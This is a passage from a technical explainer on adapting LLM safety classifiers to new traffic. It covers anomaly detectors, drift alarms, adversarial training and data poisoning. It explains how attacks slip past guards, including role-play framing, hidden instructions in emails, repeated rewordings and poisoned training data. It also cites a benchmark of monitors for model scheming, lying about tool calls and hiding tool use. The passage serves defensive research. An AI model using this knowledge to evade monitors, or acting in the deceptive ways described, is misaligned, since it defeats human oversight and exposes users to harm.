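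## Can it catch an attack that is absent from the labelled data?

Adversarial alignment could plausibly help a safety classifier recognize a familiar harm in a new style. It is much less likely to help with a new kind of attack, even one that already occurs in the unlabelled traffic, because such attacks are too rare to influence the alignment and nothing in DANN's objective connects them with the harmful class. Anomaly detectors instead flag prompts that look unfamiliar. They catch some unseen attacks but also raise false alarms when harmless users do something new.

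### Three ways for an attack to be new

The easiest new attack to catch is a known harm in a new style. Suppose the labelled data contain plain requests for malware, and users start making the same requests inside a role-play. Most role-plays in the traffic are harmless, so the unlabelled data contain many harmless examples of the style. The domain classifier can learn the style from these, and the feature extractor can learn to discard it. This helps if a request for malware then produces much the same features with and without the role-play, and if the guard relies on those features. A cipher that only attackers use is harder to catch, because there are no harmless examples to learn the style from.

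The traffic may also already contain a new kind of attack when the team collects it. For example, the labelled attacks might all be harmful requests typed by users, while the traffic includes emails with hidden instructions for the model. Alignment then trains on these injections without labels that mark them as attacks. It can help only if the feature extractor already places the injections closer to the labelled attacks than to harmless prompts, or if a chain of similar prompts connects them to labelled attacks, as in the guarantee by Wu and colleagues.

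If an attack is invented after the team has collected its data, alignment can't use examples of it. Alignment could still help by accident, if it stops the guard from relying on a quirk of the labelled data that would also have made it misclassify the new attack. Fomin's held-out-dataset test comes close to this case, and DANN changed accuracy there by only 0.4 points.

### Rare attacks in small batches

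Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and that each training batch contains 256 unlabelled prompts. The average number of attacks per batch is

$$256 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 0.0256,$$

or one attack about every 39 batches. With the 64 target examples per batch that Ganin and colleagues used, it would be one every 156. If 47% of the labelled data are attacks, the 256 labelled prompts in the same batch include about 120 of them.

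Over 10,000 training steps, the domain classifier receives 2.56 million unlabelled prompts, of which only about 256 are attacks of any kind. When a batch contains one attack, it contributes 0.4% of the target's share of the domain loss. Larger batches would contain attacks more often, but attacks would still make up 0.01% of the unlabelled prompts. Harmless traffic therefore almost entirely determines which features the extractor learns to discard.

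An unseen attack can lose its distinctive features in the process. Take a guard with two features, where $z_1$ measures how openly harmful a prompt is and $z_2$ how much pasted text it contains. The guard flags prompts with $z_1$ above 1 (the numbers are invented):

| Prompt | $z_1$ | $z_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled, harmless question | 0 | 0 |
| Labelled, harmful request | 2 | 0 |
| Traffic, harmless email to summarize | 0 | 3 |
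| Traffic, email with a hidden instruction | 0.4 | 3 |

The domain classifier can recognize the emails by $z_2$, so the extractor learns to discard that feature. This is an improvement for the harmless emails, which are nearly all of them. But it also reduces the distance between the email with the hidden instruction and a harmless question from about 3 to 0.4. The guard missed that email both before and after alignment, but before alignment $z_2$ at least marked it, along with all the harmless emails, as unlike anything in the labelled data.

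If the injection had started at $z_1 = 1.5$, discarding $z_2$ would have left it close to the labelled attacks, but the guard would have caught it anyway. Alignment is useful in intermediate cases, where a prompt contains a known harm that the guard would recognize if the new style did not lower the prompt's score.

Label shift adds to the problem, because matching the features exactly would make far too much harmless traffic resemble attacks.

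### Enriching the unlabelled pool

A team could make attacks more common in the unlabelled data by keeping only suspicious prompts. Suppose a million prompts include 50 attacks of a familiar kind and 50 of a new kind. The existing guard flags 90% of the familiar attacks, 10% of the new ones and 1% of harmless prompts (again, the numbers are invented):

| | All traffic | Flagged traffic |
|---|---|---|
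| Familiar attacks | 50 | 45 |
| New attacks | 50 | 5 |
| Harmless prompts | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Batches of 256 per new attack | 78 | 8 |

New attacks appear about ten times as often in the batches, but their share of all attacks has fallen from a half to a tenth. The five new attacks that remain are also the most similar to known attacks. The harmless prompts are a biased sample too, because they are all false alarms. A guard aligned with this pool adapts to the oddest 1% of harmless traffic, which may have little in common with the rest.

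Statisticians often correct a biased sample by weighting each example by one over its probability of selection. Here that would also undo the enrichment, because attacks would again make up one part in 10,000 of the domain loss. Weighting also can't correct for a kind of attack that the guard never flags, because the sample contains no examples of it.

Signals that don't depend on the guard, such as user reports or suspended accounts, would give the pool a different bias, and adding a random sample of traffic would keep ordinary prompts in it. Labelling the flagged prompts instead would be slow, because a random 1,000 of them would contain about five attacks, most of them familiar.

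### Leaving room for unknown classes

DANN assumes that the source and target contain the same classes. Open-set domain adaptation allows the target to contain classes that the source lacks. Saito, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, point out that ordinary alignment matches these unknown classes to known ones, which makes them hard to detect. Their method gives the label classifier one extra output for "unknown" and has no separate domain classifier. If $p_u$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to "unknown" for a target example, the adversarial loss is

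$$L_u = -t\ln p_u - (1-t)\ln(1-p_u), \qquad t = 0.5.$$

The classifier minimizes $L_u$ by keeping $p_u$ at 0.5 for every target example. The feature extractor maximizes $L_u$, through a gradient reversal layer, by moving $p_u$ away from 0.5. The loss is 0.69 at $p_u = 0.5$ and 1.20 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so the extractor can increase it by either lowering $p_u$, which matches the example to a known class, or raising $p_u$, which rejects it as unknown. With $t = 1$, the extractor could increase the loss only by lowering $p_u$, so the method would align all target examples with the source data, as DANN does.

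In one experiment, Saito and colleagues tested their method on the Office photographs, with ten classes in both domains and another eleven only in the target. They report better results in almost all scenarios than an SVM that rejects unlikely examples, whether or not the SVM used features from gradient reversal. But their method rejected many known objects as unknown, so its average accuracy was usually higher with the unknown class included than on the ten known classes alone.

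The loss also doesn't indicate which target examples *should* be unknown. Its gradient pushes $p_u$ away from 0.5, so an unseen attack that starts at 0.45 moves towards the known classes and one that starts at 0.55 moves away from them. *Attract or Distract* (2019) uses the same loss only as a first step and describes the resulting boundary as rough. *Against Adversarial Learning* (Mao, Shen and Chung, 2020) proposes another way to separate known from unknown classes, with no extra settings to tune, and reports a significant improvement over several earlier methods.

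Universal domain adaptation, which You, Long and colleagues proposed in 2019, also allows for source classes that are missing from the target. For a guard, these could be old jailbreaks no longer in use. The method weights each example in the alignment by how closely it resembles the other domain and how certain the label classifier is about it. A separate domain classifier, which the extractor isn't trained to fool, measures the resemblance. The method rejects target examples as unknown if they look unlike the source and the label classifier is uncertain about them. An attack that the guard confidently classifies as harmless could still pass.

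Both approaches were designed for classes of objects, and about half of the target classes in the Office experiment were unknown. In real traffic, most unfamiliar prompts are harmless ones on new topics, so a guard that sent everything in its unknown class for review would mostly send harmless prompts.

### Flagging unfamiliar conversations

An anomaly detector scores how much an input differs from a set of reference data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such detectors help a guard model catch problems absent from its training data. Existing guards have already trained on vast safety datasets, so the researchers trained their own on 85,164 labelled conversations that exclude seven kinds of failure. Their benchmark, MOOD, measures how many of these failures a guard finds. Of the seven,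 only jailbreaks are attacks by a user, and the rest are misbehaviour by the model, such as lying about a failed tool call.

The two most useful anomaly detectors work differently. One fine-tunes a language model on safe conversations and measures perplexity, which is high if the model finds the words of a new conversation unlikely. The other takes the guard's final-layer activations $z$ and computes their Mahalanobis distance from the safe training conversations,

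$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations on those conversations. If the features are uncorrelated, this counts each deviation in standard deviations. A difference of 5 then matters ten times as much for a feature with a standard deviation of 1 as for one with a standard deviation of 10.

Feng and colleagues added the anomaly score to the guard's score, with the largest weight that didn't reduce recall on familiar harms. They set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows recall for guards based on Gemma 2 9B:

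| Failure | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
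| Familiar harms | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average of all eight rows | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published averages include the familiar harms. Over the seven unseen failures alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2% with both detectors. Recall rose most on jailbreaks, but the guard still missed nearly all insecure code and deception about tools. Perplexity helps little if only a few words of a conversation are unusual, because it averages over every word.

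Other ways to improve the guard worked less well. An ensemble of five guards averaged 37.1% recall because its members tended to make the same mistakes. In a separate test with Qwen2.5 models, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard combined with the best anomaly detectors did at least as well as a plain 32-billion-parameter guard. More varied training data helped with only some failures. For most failures, a guard whose training data also included the other six caught about as many cases as six separate guards combined, each trained on just one of those six.

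The gain in recall can bring more false positives when harmless users change their behaviour. When Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, the plain guard flagged none, the guard with perplexity flagged 10.9%, and the guard with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data cut the Mahalanobis guard's rate to 7.6% without lowering average recall.

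That repair is easy if a team knows what has changed and can confirm that the new conversations are safe. Adding unlabelled traffic to the reference data would be even easier, but the detector could then learn to treat any attacks in that traffic as normal.

### Learning only from safe examples

Anomaly detection should be easier if a detector first learns which features indicate harm. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* does this for models that accept both images and text:

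1. At each layer of the model, train a linear classifier to tell 100 safe inputs from 100 openly harmful ones that contain no jailbreak.
2. Represent each input by the probabilities from these classifiers, leaving out layers where the classifier is less than 90% accurate.
3. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the probabilities for safe inputs only.
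4. Flag any input whose probabilities the autoencoder reconstructs badly.

Jailbreaks that fool the model's final layer can still be detectable in earlier layers, where their probabilities tend to lie between those of safe and openly harmful inputs. The average detection AUC over five unseen attack methods was 0.9999 on each of three models. When the safe test inputs came from a different dataset, it fell to between 0.968 and 0.982.

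These results concern known types of harm presented in new ways. When the researchers gave the autoencoder raw activations instead of the probabilities, the average AUC dropped to between 0.15 and 0.48, which is worse than guessing. The method therefore needs the labelled harmful inputs, and it may not work for an attack whose content is unlike the content of those inputs.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, use no harmful examples. They convert a language model's activations into sparse autoencoder features, group about 206,000 safe examples into clusters, and keep only the features that are active most often. The anomaly score of a new input is its distance from the nearest cluster centre, measured on those features. They also tested a version that adjusts the sparse autoencoder to each cluster and scores inputs by how badly it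 reconstructs their activations. Both versions assume that similar safe inputs share a small set of active features, so a detector can ignore most of the thousands of others.

The table shows the range of results on five models with at least 8 billion parameters. The unsafe test data were harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks:

| Detector | AUC | Recall at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
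| Distance from nearest cluster | 0.856–0.937 | 26.4–67.5% |
| Reconstruction within the cluster | 0.896–0.919 | 45.0–71.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.843–0.914 | 40.9–64.1% |
| Probe trained on labelled unsafe examples | 0.972–0.993 | 90.5–96.4% |

The new detectors are only slightly better than the much older Mahalanobis distance. All three miss far more unsafe data than a probe trained on labelled unsafe data, although the probe would lose some of this advantage on harms its labels don't cover.

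Unfamiliar harmless text is again the main weakness. When Chen and colleagues added two new kinds of harmless text to the test, the AUC of the cluster distance fell to between 0.265 and 0.750 across six models, and was below 0.5 on three of them. Calibrating each cluster's score with 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data raised the AUC to between 0.962 and 0.986. But this calibration used labelled examples of the harms in the test, so the result is little evidence of how well the detector would catch unknown attacks.

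### Alarms for a whole stream of traffic

A team can also monitor the guard's scores over many prompts and investigate when their distribution changes. This requires no labels, but an alarm doesn't identify which prompts are attacks. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested alarms based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic. For a window of the most recent $w$ scores, it is

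$$D_w = \sup_s \big|\hat F_w(s) - \hat F_{\text{ref}}(s)\big|,$$

where $\hat F_w(s)$ is the share of scores in the window that are at most $s$, and $\hat F_{\text{ref}}(s)$ is the same share in earlier reference traffic. The alarm goes off if $D_w$ exceeds a threshold calibrated on harmless streams.

Leong tested four safety classifiers on 800 simulated streams, each with 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different distribution, most of them harmful. In 86.8% of cases, the alarm went off after the change and did not go off on a matching stream with no change. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts. The false alarm rate on unchanged streams was between 2.0% and 9.5%, depending on the classifier.

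Few real attacks would change traffic so abruptly. If a new attack makes up a share $\pi$ of traffic and its scores have the distribution $G$, the mixture differs from the reference by

$$\sup_s\big|(1-\pi)F_{\text{ref}}(s) + \pi G(s) - F_{\text{ref}}(s)\big| = \pi\,\sup_s\big|G(s)-F_{\text{ref}}(s)\big| \le \pi.$$

An attack that makes up one prompt in 10,000 can shift the true KS statistic by at most 0.0001. In one of Leong's experiments, the alarm threshold was 0.19 or 0.29, depending on the amount of reference data. In a simulation of constant low-rate attacks, the KS alarm needed attacks to make up 20% of prompts to detect at least 80% of them. CUSUM and EWMA, which accumulate small deviations over time, needed a share of 4%, still 400 times the one-in-10,000 rate, and took more than 900 prompts.

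The attacks that a guard misses most confidently are the hardest to detect this way, because they get the same scores as harmless prompts. When Leong streamed 22 attacks that had fooled one of the classifiers, that classifier's alarm failed in 38 of 40 runs.

Variety in harmless traffic can also cause false alarms. With a mixture of ordinary questions, code, creative writing and longer conversations, the KS alarm's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on a representative sample brought it down to 2.6%. For CUSUM, one run gave false alarms on nearly every stream and another on only 6.6% of them, and Leong could not explain the difference.

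### Estimating when the guard is wrong

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, monitor an estimate of the guard's errors instead of its scores. They train two probes on the guard's internal activations, one to estimate the probability that a "safe" verdict is wrong and the other to do the same for "unsafe" verdicts. The probes learn from examples that a language model labelled according to the company's policy. If a verdict is more likely wrong than right, the system reverses it.

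Across three guards and two datasets, these corrections caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe content that the guards had missed. The share of safe content blocked fell in three of the six combinations and rose by up to 7 percentage points in the other three.

To detect drift, Sandoval and Topcu count how often the probes flag likely errors and raise an alarm if the count stays above its usual level. They tested this on Llama Guard 3 with ten categories of harm that they had left out of the probes' training, though Llama Guard 3 may have been trained on similar content. After 2,000 ordinary items, the share from the new category rose steadily from 0 to 30% over the next 19,000. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. By my calculation, about 420 items from the new category had arrived by then.

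The alarm based on estimated errors gave false alarms in 14 of 90 runs on clean traffic. A KS alarm on the guard's scores gave none in those runs and also detected all 100 campaigns, at a median share of 13.4%. Estimating errors therefore gave slightly earlier warnings but more false ones. Neither alarm was tested on rare attacks arriving at a constant low rate.

After an alarm, the team labels a sample of the new traffic and updates the probes. An updated probe passed the acceptance test in 79 of 100 cases, after a median of 600 labels. But the test only required recall and the share of safe content blocked to stay within 5 points of their earlier levels. Recall improved in 44 of the 79 cases, and the median change was 1.4 points. In one of the cases where updating the probes was not enough, fine-tuning the guard on the team's existing labels raised its recall by 6.3 points.

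Sandoval and Topcu also ran five sequences of campaigns, adding each new category to the reference traffic after a successful repair. Two sequences ended with a campaign that raised no alarm, because the reference traffic already contained so much harmful material that the new category hardly changed the counts. Without an alarm, the team labels nothing, so it can't find out whether the guard is missing the new attack.

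## What changes when the attacker reacts to the classifier?

An attacker looks for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so the target domain depends on the classifier, unlike when the data changes because of a new camera or a new hospital. The attacker can start looking after the developer has finished adapting the classifier, so an error rate measured on last month's traffic may not hold next month. An attacker who sends prompts to a company also writes part of the unlabelled data that the company uses to adapt its classifier.

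Suppose that a guard catches 95% of all rewordings of a harmful request (the numbers are invented). An attacker who picks one rewording at random succeeds 5% of the time. If the attacker can try 20, and each has an independent 5% chance, the probability that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

The guard's recall on a fixed test set is 95% in both cases. The relevant error rate for the persistent attacker is the adversarial error,

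$$R_T^{\text{adv}}(h) = \Pr\nolimits_{(x,y)\sim T}\big[h(\tilde x)\neq y \ \text{ for some } \tilde x \in B(x)\big],$$

where $B(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that the attacker can produce. Fomin's held-out-dataset test measures only the ordinary error, because nobody wrote its prompts to defeat the probes it tests.

### Adversarial examples as a target domain

For image classifiers, the standard defence is adversarial training. At each training step, the developer alters some images so that the network misclassifies them, then trains the network on them with their true labels. The strongest alterations take many small steps to compute, so developers often use a single large step to save time. The network may then learn to resist only single-step attacks.

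Song, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation*, treat clean images as the source domain and adversarial examples as the target domain. Their method, ATDA, trains on clean images and single-step adversarial examples, and adds a penalty for differences between the network's outputs on the two:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac1k\,\|\mu_C-\mu_A\|_1 + \frac1{k^2}\,\|\Sigma_C-\Sigma_A\|_1.$$

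Here $k$ is the number of classes, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the outputs on clean ($C$) and altered ($A$) images. Another loss pulls images of the same class together, and there is no domain classifier.

Clean images and their altered copies are much easier to align than training prompts and real traffic. Every clean image has an altered copy of the same class, so there is no label shift. The developer also knows the labels of the altered images, which makes this easier than unsupervised domain adaptation.

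The table shows accuracy in percent on clean images and under a multi-step attack that neither method used in training. The attacker had full access to the network. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Single-step training, clean | Single-step training, attacked | ATDA, clean | ATDA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
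| Fashion-MNIST | 90.9 | 7.4 | 85.5 | 68.6 |
| SVHN | 86.6 | 44.4 | 82.9 | 53.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.2 | 49.5 | 84.8 | 58.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.7 | 18.0 | 61.6 | 26.2 |

Part of this gain compensates for a weak training attack. On Fashion-MNIST, training on multi-step adversarial examples without alignment gave 76.5% accuracy under attack, better than ATDA, and adding alignment lowered it to 75.5%. But on the two CIFAR datasets, adding alignment to multi-step training raised accuracy under attack by about 7 points.

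Retests by the developers of competing methods were less favourable. Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (*Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, 2020) trained ATDA on MNIST with a smaller learning rate. Accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.0% under the single-step attack but fell from 74.0% to 19.9% under a multi-step attack. ATDA's apparent robustness to the multi-step attack may therefore have depended on incomplete training. Liu and colleagues also added the alignment losses to multi-step training on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. This gave no improvement and reduced accuracy under attacks that start from a random point.

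### A domain classifier for altered images

Levi, Attias and Kontorovich (2022), in *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning*, use DANN itself. Their method, DIAL, takes clean images as the source and adversarial examples as the target. With $\lambda$ as the alignment weight, the objective is

$$E = \bar L_y^{\text{clean}} + c\,\bar L_{\text{rob}} - \lambda\big(\bar L_d^{\text{clean}} + \bar L_d^{\text{altered}}\big).$$

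The robust loss $L_{\text{rob}}$, weighted by $c$, has two versions. DIAL-CE uses the ordinary label loss on the altered images. DIAL-KL penalizes differences between the predictions for an image and its altered copy.

During training, the attack could change each pixel by up to about 3% of its range. Levi and colleagues then tested the networks on CIFAR-10 against attacks that limit the change to the whole image instead of to each pixel. The table shows accuracy in percent. The per-pixel attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks.

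| Method | Clean | Limit per pixel | Unseen: limit on squared changes | Unseen: limit on absolute changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step adversarial training | 85.1 | 51.5 | 76.8 | 76.2 |
| ATDA | 76.9 | 40.1 | 66.3 | 65.8 |
| DIAL-CE | 89.6 | 49.9 | 80.5 | 80.0 |
| DIAL-KL | 85.3 | 53.8 | 76.1 | 74.8 |

DIAL-CE did better than adversarial training on the two unseen types of attack but worse on AutoAttack, while DIAL-KL did the reverse. DIAL-CE's gain on the unseen types was no larger than its gain on clean images. Under the attack with a limit on squared changes, DIAL-CE and ordinary adversarial training each still classified correctly about 90% of the images they had got right before the attack, so DIAL-CE's advantage there came from making fewer mistakes on clean images.

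Without the domain classifier, DIAL-CE lost 1.8 points on clean images and 2.5 points under a multi-step attack of the kind used in training. But the full DIAL-CE beat standard adversarial training by 4.5 points on clean images, so most of that difference must come from something else. It is probably because DIAL-CE also trains on clean images, whereas standard adversarial training uses only altered ones.

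### From altered images to rewritten prompts

An attacker who rewords a request, like one who alters an image, wants to change the classifier's answer while keeping the content. A safety team could copy DIAL's set-up by using a language model to reword labelled prompts, then training a domain classifier on the originals and the rewordings. Each rewording would keep the original prompt's label, so both domains would contain the same share of attacks. This would avoid the label shift that makes it hard to align a training set with real traffic.

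Prompts have no equivalent of the small limit on how much each pixel of an image can change. Changing every pixel by 3% doesn't turn a cat into a dog, so the developer can safely keep the label. But changing a single word can make a harmless request harmful, while a harmful request translated into another language is still harmful even though every word has changed. Some rewordings also soften a harmful request until it is harmless, which makes the old label wrong.

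The set $B(x)$ is therefore unknown for prompts. A team can train on every kind of rewording that its language model produces, but an attacker may use a kind the model doesn't produce. Levi and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem for images, where nobody can control which attacks a network will face after deployment.

### Robustness on an unlabelled target

The images in ATDA and DIAL come from one dataset. A guard has to cope with a natural shift and an attacker at the same time, and without target labels. Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues (2024), in *DART*, extend the standard bound on target error to this case:

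$$R_T^{\text{adv}}(h) \le R_S(h) + \sup_{\tilde T}\big[d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,\tilde T) + 2\eta(S,\tilde T)\big] + \text{sampling error}.$$

The attacker may replace each target example $x$ with any member of $B(x)$, producing an altered target sample $\tilde T$. The bound uses the worst such sample, which is at least as bad as the original target because the attacker can leave every example unchanged. The bound can stay high even when DANN makes the original target indistinguishable from the source, because small alterations may separate the domains again or raise the ideal joint error.

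The ideal joint error $\eta$ requires target labels, so the bound can't be minimized directly. But the classifier in use can't have a lower joint error than the ideal one, which gives

$$\eta(S,\tilde T) \le R_S(h) + R_{\tilde T}(h).$$

The method, also called DART, estimates the last term with predicted labels:

1. Train a network with DANN and use its predictions to label the target examples.
2. Alter the target examples in each batch so that they are both easier to tell from the source and harder to classify according to the predicted labels.
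3. Update the network to reduce the source loss, the difference between the domains and the loss on the altered target examples.
4. From time to time, check the network's accuracy on the target, and use it to predict new labels if it has improved.

Wang and colleagues tested DART on 46 pairs of domains. The table shows average accuracy in percent under AutoAttack, which could change each pixel by at most 2/255. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. The third row shows a simple alternative that labels the target data with DANN's predictions, then applies ordinary adversarial training to it.

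| Method | Digits | Office-Home | PACS | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 53.4 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training on the source | 61.7 | 29.9 | 47.0 | 28.5 |
| Adversarial training on the target with predicted labels | 68.6 | 39.8 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| DART with clean source images | 74.4 | 39.6 | 72.6 | 71.3 |

DANN was 73.0% accurate on clean VisDA images, and the attack reduced that to zero. Adversarial training on the source recovered only part of the lost accuracy, which suggests that robustness transfers poorly between domains. DART did best on three of the four datasets, but the simple alternative was within 3 points on two of those. On Office-Home, DART did slightly worse than the simple alternative with clean source images and 1.8 points better with altered ones.

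Alignment made a clear difference here, unlike in most of the tests on text. When Wang and colleagues removed the domain classifier from DART, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 98.2% to 90.8% for SVHN to MNIST, from 66.5% to 44.8% for synthetic digits to MNIST-M, and from 79.5% to 76.1% for photographs to sketches. They used a small labelled target sample to choose all settings and to decide when to replace the predicted labels. A developer without such a sample would probably get lower accuracy.

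### Why adversarial training conflicts with adaptation

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, argue that ordinary adversarial training has little effect on adapted networks. Without target labels, it can only train the network to give the same answer for an example and its altered copy. If a guard flags a request for malware but misses a reworded version, this training could make its answers consistent by teaching it to flag either both requests or neither.

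An inequality describes the conflict. Let $D(h(\tilde x),h(x))$ be the share of target examples for which the network's answer changes when an attacker alters them. Then

$$R_{\tilde T}(h) + R_T(h) \le D\big(h(\tilde x),h(x)\big) + 2R_T(h).$$

Both terms on the right depend on the network's answers to unaltered examples. Training can reduce the first term by changing correct answers to match wrong ones, which raises the second. Huang and colleagues call this entanglement.

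Their solution, confusingly also named DART, has two steps. The developer first adapts a network in the usual way, for example with CDAN, and freezes it as a teacher. A second network then learns to reproduce the teacher's answer to each clean target example, both for that example and for its altered copy. Training gives less weight to answers about which the teacher is uncertain. Because the teacher no longer changes, a wrong answer on an altered example can't spread to the clean one. With $h^*$ as the teacher, the bound becomes

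$$R_{\tilde T}(h) + R_T(h) \le D\big(h(\tilde x),h^*(x)\big) + D\big(h(x),h^*(x)\big) + 2R_T(h^*).$$

The second network also learns the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher is wrong about 20% of the target, the bound is at least 0.4 even when the second network copies it perfectly. If the teacher had matched attacks to the harmless class, the second network would consistently let them through.

The averages for six pairs of domains in the Office dataset were:

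| Method | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CDAN | 88.2% | 34.7% |
| CDAN with adversarial training | 69.9% | 59.1% |
| CDAN with the two-step method | 88.0% | 87.4% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 24 points, so "little effect" is an exaggeration. The larger problem was the loss of 18 points on clean images. Wang and colleagues' alternative avoided this loss on VisDA, where it was 77.7% accurate on clean images, compared with 73.0% for DANN. It trains on labels that DANN has already assigned, so the answers for clean examples can't drift. This result supports Huang and colleagues' explanation, but also shows that a much simpler method can avoid the conflict.

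The 87.4% figure is probably too high. When adapted from Amazon to webcam images, the two-step method was 94.1% accurate on clean images and 94.7% under attack. A strong attack can't raise accuracy, because it could always leave an image unchanged, so this attack must have missed some of the network's weaknesses. AutoAttack, which Wang and colleagues used, is a harder test.

### Poisoned training data

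An attacker who can add examples to the training data may be able to make adaptation fail. In *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021) added mislabelled images to the source data, then trained DANN and several of its successors on the combined data. In most tests, they added up to a tenth as many images as the target dataset contained.

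On four pairs of digit datasets, mislabelled source images lowered DANN's accuracy by at most 8 points. Mislabelled target images lowered it from between 76% and 93% to below 6%, and the accuracy of CDAN and MCD also collapsed. In the source, many correctly labelled images outweigh the few wrong ones. But the developer has no correct labels for the target, so the false labels are the only ones there, and DANN matches target classes to the wrong source classes.

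Mehra and colleagues also prove a lower bound that explains how this can happen while training appears to succeed. Let $\Delta$ be the share of examples whose features have different correct labels in the two domains, taking whichever domain gives the larger share. If $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions of features, then

$$R_T(h) \ge \Delta - R_S(h) - D_{\text{TV}}.$$

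For example, with $\Delta = 0.5$, a source error of 0.04 and a distance of 0.06, the target error is at least 0.40. Better alignment and a lower source error would raise this minimum.

Networks pretrained on ImageNet were less vulnerable. On the Office dataset, DANN lost between 15 and 47 points to the same kind of poisoning. Losses were still 11 to 53 points with the importance weights of Tachet des Combes and colleagues, which correct for label shift.

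A guard's most exposed labelled data are probably public jailbreak collections and user reports, because outsiders can contribute to both. Unlabelled traffic is even easier to influence, since anyone with an account can add to it. In their main experiments, Mehra and colleagues poisoned only the labelled data, so their results don't show how much damage an attacker could do through traffic alone. The risk may be greater if a team trains on its guard's own predictions, as Piet and colleagues did, because an attack that the guard misses then enters the training data labelled as harmless.

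Mehra and colleagues propose testing new adaptation methods on poisoned data as well as on the usual benchmarks, to show how easily a method matches the wrong classes. They don't offer a defence. Pretrained features reduce the damage but don't eliminate it.

A safety team needs a labelled sample of traffic anyway, and if its own staff label it, that sample would reveal a general collapse in accuracy but not a narrower attack. In another experiment, Mehra and colleagues used correctly labelled but slightly altered images to make a network misclassify one chosen target image, which would hardly change the network's average accuracy. To guard against such an attack, the team would also need to control who can add training data, for example by limiting how many examples come from any one account.
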